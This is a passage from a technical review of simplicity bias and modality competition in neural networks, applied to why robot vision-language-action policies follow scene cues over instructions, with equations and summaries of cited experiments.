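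They found the same pattern in images. Each picture joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pictures perfectly from the digit, and randomising the photograph had no effect on their scores. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell cars from trucks without a digit. Since the digit allows 100% accuracy, this experiment doesn't show whether the networks preferred it because it was simpler or because it was more reliable.

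In another experiment, they added noise to the linear coordinate so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, and combined it with seven-slab coordinates that always predicted it. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored between 94% and 95% on new examples, but fell to 50% when the linear coordinate was randomized. They hadn't used any of the fully reliable features, although networks trained on those features alone scored 100%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't change the outcome.

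The training accuracy in that experiment was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above what the linear coordinate alone allows. The networks must have memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that covered them. In the block task, when the background matches the correct side in 95% of demonstrations, a network could similarly memorise the crossed demonstrations and still use the background everywhere else.

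### What the theorems cover

Shah and colleagues also proved that a small network must behave this way on a simplified version of their data. Each input has *d* coordinates. The first, *x*₁, is linear and takes the values −1 and 1. The second, *x*₂, is a three-slab coordinate with the values −1, 0 and 1. The rest are random noise. The network has *k* hidden units and computes

*f*(*x*) = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ ReLU(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ),

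where ReLU(*u*) is *u* when *u* is positive and 0 otherwise. The output weights *v*ⱼ are fixed at plus or minus 1/√*k*, and training changes only the input weights *w*ᵢⱼ, which start small and random. The loss is the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once the margin reaches 1.

The theorem states that, with high probability, a fixed number of gradient steps is enough to make the test error very small, and that the weights are then

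|*w*₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√*k* and |*w*₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(*dk*) log *d*)).

The O means "at most a constant times". The weight on the linear coordinate is therefore larger than the weight on the slab coordinate by a factor of at least about √*d*, or 100 for inputs with 10,000 coordinates. The slab weights hardly move from their starting values. The network relies on the linear coordinate even if the gap between the two classes is much wider in the slab coordinate.

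The reason is that, while the weights are small, the gradient depends mostly on each feature's average value in each class. If the slab's outer bands are equally common, the slab coordinate averages zero in both classes, so the gradient has almost no component that would increase the slab weights. In the block task, the background matches the action every time, while the instruction and the layout each match it only half the time, so the gradient favours the background early in training.

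Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the result to a much broader class of data. They object that "feature" is a vague term, and that earlier experiments avoided the problem by building the features into the data. They define simplicity bias using a projection *P*, which keeps a few directions of the input space and discards the rest. A network has simplicity bias if its output hardly changes when one replaces the discarded part of an input with the same part of another example, even though a separate model could classify accurately from that part alone.

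They proved that very wide networks with one hidden layer end up with this bias under two main conditions: the features are independent of one another within each class, and exactly one of them is linearly separable. The number of other useful features makes no difference. In experiments, they also found that networks trained on photographs depended on a low-dimensional projection of the input.

Neither theorem covers the block task with a changing layout. Both assume that the complex feature is a single coordinate that predicts the label by itself, but the instruction predicts the label only when combined with the layout. The instruction and the layout are also not independent within a class, because given that the correct action is "left", the layout determines the instruction. The theorems therefore make it plausible that a network will take the scene route in this task, but they don't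 prove it.

### Easy features suppress harder ones

Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a network tends to use the features that are easiest to decode from it before training. They made images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. In untrained versions of two standard image networks, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained the networks on data in which two of the features predicted the label equally well. The order stayed the same, with colour much easier to decode than shape in networks trained on that pair, and shape easier to decode than texture in networks trained on that one. In some cases, training even made the less decodable feature harder to decode, although it predicted the label perfectly.

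In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen set an easy feature against a more reliable hard one. Each input had 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could read, and the other half carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Exclusive-or is the same computation as multiplying *g* by *l* in the block task, with different coding. The hard feature predicted the label 90% of the time, and they varied the reliability of the easy one. When the easy feature predicted the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one.

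This result supports the view that a network will use the background instead of combining the instruction with the layout. It applies less clearly to the fixed-layout version, where neither route needs an exclusive-or. The experiment also used only 256 training examples and a five-layer network.

### How availability can outweigh predictivity

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability independently. For each example, they chose a label *y* of +1 or −1 and drew two numbers, a core feature *z*_c and a shortcut feature *z*_s, each from a normal distribution with mean *yμ* and variance 1. A larger *μ* separates the classes more, which makes the feature more predictive. A predictivity of 90% requires *μ* = 1.28, and 85% requires *μ* = 1.04.

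They then hid both numbers in a list of 100 inputs. They multiplied each number by its own random direction and by an amplification factor *α*, and added the results:

*x* = *α*_s *w*_s *z*_s + *α*_c *w*_c *z*_c.

To add nesting, they passed a feature's part of the sum through one or more random nonlinear layers first.

Even a statistically optimal classifier makes some use of the shortcut, because both features carry information and correlate with each other. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined a network's shortcut bias as its reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance. Reliance is how closely the answers follow the sign of the shortcut feature minus how closely they follow the sign of the core feature, measured on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. The bias runs from −1 to +1, and zero means that the network uses the shortcut exactly as much as its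 predictivity justifies.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever was amplified more. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one such case, the bias was 0.53. The bias grew with the number of layers when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and had a predictivity of 85%, compared with 90% for the core feature. Networks with nonlinear hidden units had a larger bias than linear ones, and nesting the core feature more deeply also increased the bias.

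The same thing happened in images where a circle's colour carried one feature and a square's colour the other. ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the larger shape. It favoured the shortcut shape even when that shape was less predictive, if it was four times as large as the other.

To explain why linear and nonlinear networks differ, Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel, an approximation to the training of very wide networks. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are. In this approximation, the network's answer for a new input is a weighted combination of the training labels, and the weights depend on the similarities between inputs. The researchers derived the kernels for two-layer networks and calculated how sensitive the learned function is to a small change in each feature's amplification.

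In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. In a ReLU network they differ, and the difference has the same sign as

*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂²,

where *a* is a feature's amplification and *μ* its class separation. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of the two. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, the less reliable feature wins if its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative, so it is extremely small for slight changes in amplification, and the formula is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation and assumes that examples within a class vary very little.

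### What newer work adds

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the assumption of small variation and found that linear networks can favour shortcuts too. They model the training data as a few large clusters of examples that fit the shortcut and small clusters of exceptions. They break down the learned function into eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The network learns eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues faster, and the shortcut features correspond to eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

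These features also dominate after training has finished. For squared-error loss and cluster centres at right angles to one another, the weight on the direction of cluster *k* has the size

π*ₖ*‖*μₖ*‖ / (σ² + π*ₖ*‖*μₖ*‖²),

where π*ₖ* is the cluster's share of the examples, ‖*μₖ*‖ the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² the average variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster holds 95% of the examples and another 5%, and both centres are at distance 1. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, so the large cluster has about ten times the influence. If σ² is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.83, and if it is zero they are equal.

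Lim and colleagues' result is compatible with the kernel result of Hermann and colleagues. The shortcut's advantage comes from the number of examples that fit it in Lim and colleagues' model, and from amplification in Hermann and colleagues'. But Lim and colleagues' result does mean that linear networks are unbiased only under particular conditions. It also shows that shortcut reliance can arise with squared error, which is closer than cross-entropy to the losses of many robot policies.

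Other recent results suggest that simplicity bias is less extreme than the slab experiments imply. Paren used parity features, which require a network to tell whether certain digits contain an even or odd number of ones without knowing in advance which digits count. Longer strings make the feature harder to find, so Paren could set each feature's availability, or how easy it was to find, before training. In tests with two features, one had 8 digits and predicted the label 85% of the time, while the other varied in length and reliability. With at least 80,000 training examples, both fully connected networks and transformers used the more reliable feature in every combination of length and reliability tested.

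Networks still failed in Paren's harder tests. When the data had five easy features that were 60% reliable and one complex feature that was perfectly reliable, both kinds of network fitted about 99.9% of 8,000 training examples but struggled to learn the perfect feature once it had 10 or more digits. A constant supply of new examples helped the fully connected networks but often made the transformers worse. Across Paren's experiments, transformers coped better than fully connected networks with unreliable features, but worse with features that were hard to extract. This might matter for VLAs, which are built from transformers. However, Paren's transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the architecture may not be the only reason for the difference.

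More data can help only if the complex feature gives better predictions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that a network moves to a more complex feature when the improved fit justifies the extra complexity. In robot data where each scene always appears with the same goal, reading the goal input gives no better predictions than inferring the goal from the scene.

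The training algorithm also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, a widely used variant that adjusts the step size for each weight. On clustered data, two-layer networks trained with gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while those trained with Adam learned a curved one closer to the best possible. But Adam doesn't always remove the bias. Hermann and Lampinen used it to train the image networks that favoured colour over shape. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on the joined digits and photographs with a modified method that runs in rounds. Networks from later rounds carried much more information about the photographs than those from early rounds, so networks don't inevitably neglect the photographs.

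A network's internal activity can also be a misleading guide to which features it uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their activity. When networks had to learn the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but usually remained. However, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and networks trained with Adam and dropout (which switches off random units during training) sometimes represented the hard feature slightly more strongly.

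The easy feature dominated in these networks, but they still computed the hard one because the loss required both. So a scene cue's prominence in a robot policy's activity doesn't prove that the policy uses the cue to choose its actions.

### Is simplicity defined after the fact?

Critics can object that these explanations are circular. If researchers call a feature simple because networks use it, then "networks prefer simple features" can never be wrong. Some of the evidence is open to this objection. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to classify photographs of birds whose backgrounds correlated with the type of bird. The network relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would have, so the researchers inferred that the background was more available.

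Lim and colleagues have a similar problem. They propose a numerical measure of availability for real datasets,

*A* = *s*ᵀ*Ks* / (‖*s*‖² ‖*K*‖),

where *s* lists the labels a feature would assign to the examples, and *K* records how much a training step on each example changes the network's output on every other. The measure is high if learning the feature from one example also helps with the others. On two photograph datasets, the shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels. But Lim and colleagues had found those shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so the comparison couldn't have predicted which shortcut the network would learn.

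The best reply is to measure simplicity before training. Hermann and Lampinen did this with untrained networks, and suggested it as a way to predict, with little computation, which features a model might use. Shah and colleagues knew the number of linear pieces before training, and Paren knew the length of each parity. In all these experiments, the networks could have used the complex feature, which would have contradicted the prediction. In Paren's two-feature test, they did use a less available feature because it was more reliable.

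Researchers can also change a feature's availability and see whether the network's behaviour changes too. After their initial inference, Hermann and colleagues altered the bird photographs by enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour. Each change improved accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background. Lim and colleagues placed a patch in the corner of handwritten digits and enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, which raised its measured availability.

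These replies work best when the researcher already knows the candidate features. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that earlier measures of simplicity bias mostly depended on carefully controlled datasets. In a robot's camera image, the cue could be the background, the camera angle, the position of an object or some combination.

For a pretrained network, the comparable test measures how easily one can extract a feature from it before further training. Language researchers do this with description-length probing. They train a small classifier on the network's internal activity and calculate how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the classifier's help. A feature that the classifier learns from few examples needs few bits. *MultiContrievers* (2024) summarises earlier evidence that language models rely on misleading features when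 those features are very easy to extract.

The misleading feature doesn't always have the shorter description length. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the description lengths of intended and misleading features in GPT-2, an early language model. In a group of tasks about toxic text, the misleading feature needed 0.29 times as many bits as the intended one in one case and 3.42 times as many in another.

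### Is the scene simpler than the instruction?

On a robot, the answer can differ between measures and between versions of the same task. The block task shows this:

| Measure | Blue mat always on the left | Mats can swap |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces, once colour and word are known | tie, one each | scene route simpler, one against two |
| Amplification in the raw input | favours the background | favours the background |
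| Nesting | depends on the image and text encoders | goal route must also combine instruction and layout |
| Decodability before robot training | depends on the pretrained network | depends on the pretrained network |

Amplification is the strongest argument that the scene is simpler than the goal input. A new background changes much of the image and a new camera angle changes nearly all of it, while replacing "blue" with "red" changes one word. The experiments with larger and smaller shapes suggest that this difference should matter.

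But a VLA doesn't learn from raw pixels and letters. Its pretrained encoders have already turned both into internal representations, which could make a word more or less prominent than a background. Pretraining doesn't necessarily remove the background's advantage, since Hermann and colleagues found the same reliance on backgrounds in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. But it can change the size of that advantage. Gerigk and colleagues found very different shortcut rates when they trained VLAs with different pretrained backbones on the same demonstrations.

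How easily a network can use the goal input also depends on the input's form. A network has to process a sentence before it can tell which task the sentence describes. A task code can be a single number or a separate input for each task. A linear layer can read it directly, and a developer can strengthen it by multiplying it by a constant. The small LIBERO network with no language component used such a code without difficulty. In the fixed-layout block task, a strong task code could easily be more available than the background.

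A perfectly readable goal input doesn't make the goal simple to act on. The network has to combine the task code with the layout if the mats can swap places, and find the target object in the image if it can be anywhere. A network may therefore learn to read the goal but use it in the simplest way that works in training.

For the π models, the easiest solution seems to have been the instruction shortcut, in which the model looks up a location from the instruction without using a scene cue or searching for the object. Three other VLAs that Zhang and colleagues tested (OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA) instead went where the scene's original task would have sent them.

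Gerigk and colleagues' results make a general ranking even harder to defend. In their test with two tasks and two camera viewpoints, π0 followed the viewpoint almost every time and SmolVLA never did. In Zhang and colleagues' test, SmolVLA followed the scene and π0 followed the instruction. The experiments used different training data as well as different cues, so we can't attribute the reversal to the cues alone. But the reversal rules out the idea that scenes are simply easier for one of these models and instructions for the other.

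The claim that "the scene is simpler" therefore needs separate evidence for each combination of cue, goal input and pretrained network. Before any robot training, one could measure how many examples a small classifier on top of the pretrained network needs to identify the task from the images alone, and how many from the instructions alone. Another classifier could test how easily the named object's location can be decoded from the network, since the full goal route also requires that location. If simplicity explains the scene route, the differences between these measurements should predict the shortcut rate in crossed cases. Gerigk and colleagues come close to this test by measuring whether a policy's internal activity resembles the instructed task or the cued one, which tracks the shortcut rate well. But they calculate this measure after robot training, when the network already relies on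 one route.

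## Why is the scene route usually learned first?

When training starts from small weights, a network first learns the features that correlate most strongly with the correct output. In the block task with changing layouts, the background correlates perfectly with the action, while the instruction alone and the layout alone don't correlate with it at all. The network can therefore start learning the scene route in the first steps of training, but the goal route doesn't lower the loss until the network combines the instruction with the layout. With a fixed layout, the network no longer has to combine the two, and the order depends on how strongly it responds to the background and to the instruction.

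### How long a feature takes to learn

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the learning time for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Such a network can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, but its two layers of trainable weights make it learn differently from a network with one.

Consider a single feature. It reaches the output through a weight *w*₁ into the hidden layer and a weight *w*₂ out of it, so the network's response to the feature is *u* = *w*₁*w*₂. Let *s* be the feature's correlation with the output, meaning the average of their product over the training data. With squared error, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

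τ d*w*₁/d*t* = *w*₂(*s* − *u*) and τ d*w*₂/d*t* = *w*₁(*s* − *u*),

where *t* is training time and τ is one divided by the learning rate. If the two weights start out equal, these combine into

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

The factor (*s* − *u*) is the part of the correlation that the network hasn't fitted yet. The factor *u* appears because each weight affects the output only through the other one. While *w*₂ is close to zero, changing *w*₁ makes almost no difference to the loss. Growth is therefore slow at the start, speeds up as both weights grow, and levels off as *u* approaches *s*. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

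*u*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*u*₀),

where *u*₀ is the starting value. Learning the feature takes a time of about (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/*u*₀). The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the correlation.

Suppose one feature has a correlation of 3 and another a correlation of 1, and both start from *u*₀ = 0.001. The table shows how much of each feature the network has learned, as a percentage of its final value.

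| Time, in units of τ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 3 | 12 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Correlation 1 | 0.7 | 5 | 29 | 75 | 96 |

When the network has almost finished learning the stronger feature, it has hardly begun learning the weaker one. A network with a single layer of weights would learn both over the same period. Its response to each feature would be *s*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)), so each response would reach 63% of its final value, *s*, after time τ and 86% after 2τ.

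The calculation assumes that the features are uncorrelated and equally large, and that each predicts a separate part of the output, so learning one doesn't interfere with learning the other. In simulations, nonlinear networks followed similar curves, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the task. Later work describes the same pattern as a series of plateaus. At each plateau, the network stays near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes, until it learns another feature and the loss drops sharply. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that researchers have proved this only in certain settings, and that the whole course of training in deeper networks remains an open problem. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that in the best direction for such networks to escape their first saddle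 point, a single component dominates the weights, and more so in deeper layers.

The order also depends on the optimiser. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied Muon, a newer optimiser that aims to make each update equally large along all the directions it changes in a weight matrix. In their linear theory, a simplified Muon learns all features at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker ones first. They then trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit. On test images where the digit and the pixel disagreed, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step, relied more on the digit, while the Muon network relied more on the pixel. As they made the pixel brighter, Muon became better than SGD for recognising the digit. So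 gradient descent can give a strong cue a head start that Muon wouldn't, while Muon may help the network learn a weak cue.

### The goal route needs a product

In the block task with changing layouts, the background matches the action in all four training cases, so its correlation with the action is 1. The instruction and the layout each match the action in only two cases, so their correlations are 0. Since learning time is inversely proportional to the correlation, a linear network learns the background and never learns from the other two inputs.

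A nonlinear network can learn the goal route, but it first needs hidden units that respond to the instruction and the layout together. Suppose a hidden unit receives the sum

*r* = *w*_g *g* + *w*_l *l* + *w*_c *c*

and, for small values, outputs roughly *r* + *r*². The *r* part has a correlation of *w*_c with the action, which comes entirely from the background. The *r*² part contains the term 2*w*_g *w*_l *gl*, and *gl* is the correct action, so it has a correlation of 2*w*_g *w*_l. If all three weights are 0.01, the background's signal is 0.01 and the product's is 0.0002, which is 50 times smaller. The gradient on the instruction's weight is also proportional to the layout's weight, and vice versa. Each has to wait for the other to grow.

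This argument is weaker for ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. If a ReLU unit's weight vector has length 1, its highest possible correlation with the action is 0.5 when it uses only the background and about 0.35 when it uses only the instruction and the layout. The background's advantage is then a factor of 1.4 instead of 50, and making all the weights smaller doesn't change it. The size of the head start therefore depends on the activation function as well as the task.

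In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) argue that networks learn solutions that need few components before those that need more. The components are hidden units in fully connected networks, kernels in convolutional networks and heads in attention-based networks. In a ReLU network, the scene route needs one hidden unit and the goal route needs at least two, so by this argument too, the network should learn the scene route first.

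*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* gives a less clear-cut answer. It defines a function's leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network has to learn at once. For *d* independent inputs, the paper conjectures that the learning time grows as *d* to the power of the leap or of 2, whichever is larger. The background has a leap of 1 and the product of instruction and layout has a leap of 2, so the conjectured time grows as *d*² for both. If so, adding irrelevant inputs wouldn't widen the gap between the routes. The gap would widen if the instruction could also contain "not", as in "the mat that is not blue", because the correct action would then be a product of three inputs and the conjectured time would grow as *d*³.

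The two versions of the block task are at opposite ends of a scale of how often the blue mat is on the left. The instruction's correlation with the action equals the average value of *l*, which is 0 if the blue mat is on the left in half of the demonstrations, 0.5 if it is there in three quarters, and 1 if it is always there. In the middle of the scale, a network can first learn that "blue" usually means left, and then learn to check the layout. The first step would be an intermediate stage between ignoring the instruction and following it properly, and it resembles the instruction shortcut in π0 and π0.5.

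When the layout is fixed, neither route needs to compute a product, so signal strength alone determines which one the network learns first. If the background reaches the trainable layers three times as strongly as the instruction (a difference in availability), its correlation is 3 instead of 1, and the network learns the scene route in about a third of the time it needs for the instruction route.

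### Phases in which the network uses one input

Robot policies take in images and instructions through separate encoders, and both inputs can predict the same action. Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2023), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, worked out what happens when two such streams of input compete. Their networks are linear. In the simplest case, each stream has its own hidden layer and the network adds the results at the end, a design called late fusion. Learning then proceeds as follows:

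1. At the start, the weights of both streams are tiny, and each stream's response grows exponentially at a rate set by its own correlation with the output.
2. The stream with the higher correlation reaches full size while the other is still close to zero. The network now predicts as much of the output as it can from that stream alone.
3. The slower stream can grow only as fast as its correlation with the remaining error allows.

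Let *s*_A and *s*_B be the correlations of the faster and slower streams with the output, and let *r*_B be the slower stream's correlation with the error that remains once the network has learned the faster one. For very small starting weights, the ratio of the two learning times is

*t*_B / *t*_A = 1 + (*s*_A − *s*_B) / *r*_B.

In the fixed-layout block task, suppose the background is three times as strong as the instruction in the network's input, but only the instruction always matches the action.

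| Background matches the action in | Background's correlation | Instruction's correlation | Instruction's correlation with the remaining error | Learning time for the instruction, relative to the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of demonstrations | 2.70 | 1 | 0.19 | 10 times |
| 99% | 2.94 | 1 | 0.04 | 50 times |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1 | 0 | never learned |

In the 95% case, the instruction alone would remove all of the squared error, while the background alone would remove 81%. The network still learns the background first, because how fast it learns from an input depends on the input's size as well as its reliability. Zhang, Latham and Saxe call this superficial modality preference, where a modality is a type of input such as vision or language. Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, reproduce the effect in a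 small network, where the stream the network learns first lowers the loss by less than the one it learns later. They propose adding a separate loss that uses only the stream that is furthest behind. This could help in the fixed-layout task but not with changing layouts, because the instruction alone then doesn't predict the action.

The phase gets longer the deeper in the network the streams join. If they share the first layer, a linear network has no such phase and learns both streams together, though not equally. With a perfect match and a background three times as strong, the shared network settles on an output of 0.9*c* + 0.1*g*. That is correct on every training case, since *c* = *g*, but in a crossed case the background outweighs the instruction by nine to one. VLAs usually mix image and text inputs over many layers, so the time ratios for late fusion are a poor guide to how long a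 VLA would use only one input. The shared-layer example suggests that early mixing may not prevent the shortcut.

### Greedy learning and modality competition

Most experiments on learning order use classifiers, not robot policies. Their inputs are pairs such as colour and depth video, or sound and images, and neither input specifies which task to do.

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed that a network with several inputs comes to rely on the one it can learn from fastest and doesn't go on to learn from the others. They call this the greedy learner hypothesis. They trained networks with two branches, one for each input, that exchanged information at several layers. To measure how much a branch used the other input, they replaced the information from that input with its average and recorded the relative loss of accuracy,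 which they call the conditional utilisation rate.

In one network that recognised hand gestures, the rate was 0.63 for depth video and 0.01 for colour video, so the network barely used colour once it had depth. Wu and colleagues repeated the measurement on 80 networks trained on handwritten digits, 27 on three-dimensional objects and 60 on gestures, with varying learning rates and random starting weights. Many of these networks relied heavily on one input. When the researchers gave both branches the same input as a control, the imbalance was equally likely to favour either branch, whereas with different inputs it tended to favour the same one.

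The digit experiment comes closest to the block task. Each example had a grey image of a digit and a coloured image whose colour strongly predicted the digit in training but not in validation. A network with only the grey image reached 99% accuracy, while one with both images reached 45%. Wu and colleagues tracked how fast each network was learning from each input and inserted extra training steps for the slower one, which raised accuracy to 91%. This is good evidence that learning speed affects which input a network uses, because changing the speed also changed how much the network relied on each input.

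The damage was much smaller where both inputs stayed reliable. On objects and gestures, ordinary two-input networks did slightly better than the best one-input network, and balancing added about one point or less. Even the 45% figure is partly due to the network averaging its two branches to make a prediction. After balancing, the grey branch scored 99% by itself, but the coloured branch pulled the average down.

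Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved a related theorem for a late-fusion network with one nonlinear layer for each input. In their data, each class has its own feature in each of two input streams. Either stream is enough to identify the class in most examples, but its signal is too weak in a small fraction of them, μ₁ for the first stream and μ₂ for the second. A network trained on one stream fits the training data and has a test error of about μ₁ or μ₂, depending on the stream. A network trained on both also fits the training data, but it learns each class's feature from only one stream. Its test error is about *p*₁μ₁ + *p*₂μ₂, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that it learns the feature from the first or second stream. If the single-stream errors are 2% and 6% and the chances are equal, the network trained on both has an error of about 4%, which is worse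 than the 2% from training on the first stream alone.

Signal strength and the network's random starting weights together determine which stream prevails. Early in training, the strength Γ of each feature grows at a rate proportional to Γ to the power *q* − 1, where *q* is at least 3. For *q* = 3, the rate is proportional to the square of the current strength, so small differences widen quickly. If two features start at 0.011 and 0.010, the weaker one has only reached 0.1 when the stronger one reaches 1. If they start at 0.0011 and 0.0010, the weaker one has only reached 0.011 by that point. A stream with a much weaker signal can still prevail if its starting weights favor it, although the chance may be small. This could help explain why two training runs on the same data sometimes end with different solutions, as in Yin and colleagues' object-rotation experiment.

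The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than Huang and colleagues draw. They prove that the neglected stream's encoder has a test error of at least 1/*K* and describe this as almost random guessing. But random guessing among *K* classes has an error of 1 − 1/*K*. With ten classes, the theorem's lower bound is 10%, while guessing would give 90%. One would expect an error of 1/*K* if the encoder failed on a single class. The theorem also assumes that each stream can usually identify the class without the other, which fits the fixed-layout block task but not the version where the instruction is useless without the layout.

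Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, extended the theorem to networks whose encoders have already had some separate training. The outcome then depends on how strong each stream is when joint training begins. Extra training for the weaker stream can leave it behind, bring the two into balance, or push it so far ahead that it suppresses the other. On CREMA-D, a set of video clips of actors expressing emotions, they trained the sound encoder alone for 5 epochs (passes through the data) and varied the time for the video encoder. Increasing it from 1 epoch to 100 raised the final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%. Some of that gain may simply come from the extra training on video.

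For VLAs, this result suggests that pretraining could determine whether the network learns to use the scene or the instruction first, before any training on robot data. A pretrained network that already represents instructions well might start using them before it learns to use an unfamiliar background cue. That would fit Xie and Alanwar's result, in which a policy never learned to use a visual tag that identified the task in every frame.

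### When does a head start become permanent?

If the background always matches the instruction in the fixed-layout task, the linear theory predicts that the network never learns the instruction, because fitting the background leaves no error to learn from. If the match is imperfect, a linear network eventually learns the instruction, and in the 95% example it ends up relying entirely on the instruction. A developer who stops training after five times the background's learning time would still get a policy that follows the background, although longer training would have corrected it.

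A large network may also stop making training errors before it learns the slower input. Zhang, Latham and Saxe found that a long phase of relying on one input can become permanent when the network has more weights than the training data can determine. During that phase, the network can memorise the remaining examples using that input. Shah and colleagues' networks similarly memorised most of the exceptions to an unreliable simple feature.

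Nonlinear networks can stop learning before they use the slower input, even when using it would lower the loss. Zhang, Latham and Saxe built a task whose answer is the sum of one input and an exclusive-or of two others. ReLU networks that mixed all the inputs in the first layer sometimes learned the single input's contribution and then stopped improving. When layouts change, the goal route also needs an exclusive-or, so a robot policy might stay on the scene route even if its training data include crossed cases. This small task doesn't show how often a large pretrained network would get stuck.

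Extra training time doesn't always help. *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a network trained jointly on video and sound from CREMA-D, the video stream by itself was 35.1% accurate after 50 epochs and 35.4% after 100. Slowing the learning from sound during the early period of rapid learning raised the video stream's accuracy to 49.7% in 50 epochs, and the whole network's accuracy from 66.6% to 71.9%. Giving each stream its own loss, without treating the early period differently, raised video accuracy to 55.2%, so the early period wasn't the only opportunity to help the video stream.

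Experiments on critical learning periods provide the most direct evidence that early training can have lasting effects. The term comes from research on animals, where a temporary problem with one eye early in life can permanently impair vision. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, cut small photographs into left and right halves and fed each half to a separate pathway of an image classifier. They blurred the right half for a number of epochs, then trained for another 180 without the blur. If the blur had lasted long enough, the units in the final layer still responded only to the left half, even though both halves were now equally informative. Accuracy fell less than this would suggest, because the left half is often enough to recognise the object.

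The effect on accuracy was larger when the network needed both inputs. Kleinman and colleagues trained a transformer to recognise 400 human actions from two frames of a video, where the movement between frames is an important clue. When they temporarily took the two frames from different videos during a sensitive stage early in training, the final accuracy dropped by up to 20%. Networks that first learned to fill in missing parts of one frame using the other were much less affected.

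Depth and nonlinearity both mattered. With a single linear layer, removing one input didn't affect learning from the others. In a deep linear network, the missing input held back learning from another for a while, but the network recovered. The deep nonlinear networks didn't fully recover. Unlike the blur in these experiments, which temporarily made an input less informative, a scene cue in the robot problem makes the instruction redundant without making it less informative. The experiments suggest that adding crossed demonstrations late in training could be less effective than including them from the start, but they don't test this.

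Kleinman and colleagues conclude that developers should train on all the inputs together from the outset, because encoders trained separately may never learn to combine them. Tang and colleagues, however, got better results by training the encoders separately first. The two findings are compatible if a moderate amount of separate training prevents one input from dominating but too much makes the inputs harder to combine. Tang and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is the case. They estimated how much information about the answer emerges only when both inputs are considered together, and found that it rose at first and then fell as separate training continued. For a robot with changing layouts, the goal route needs this kind of information.

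*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) gives a more recent example of an early advantage that lasts. The longer a model trained on text alone before seeing images, the less active its visual pathway was afterwards and the less attention it paid to the image. Many VLAs also train on language first, then images and finally robot actions. Some of them still favour the scene over the instruction, which is the opposite of what their pretraining order would lead us to expect. Their preference must then come from later training or from the strength of the scene cue itself. The theory of learning from small weights applies most directly to the parts of a VLA that start untrained, such as a new action expert. This module has to learn from the robot data alone which of the pretrained network's representations to use.

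## Why does the goal route stop improving once the scene route works?

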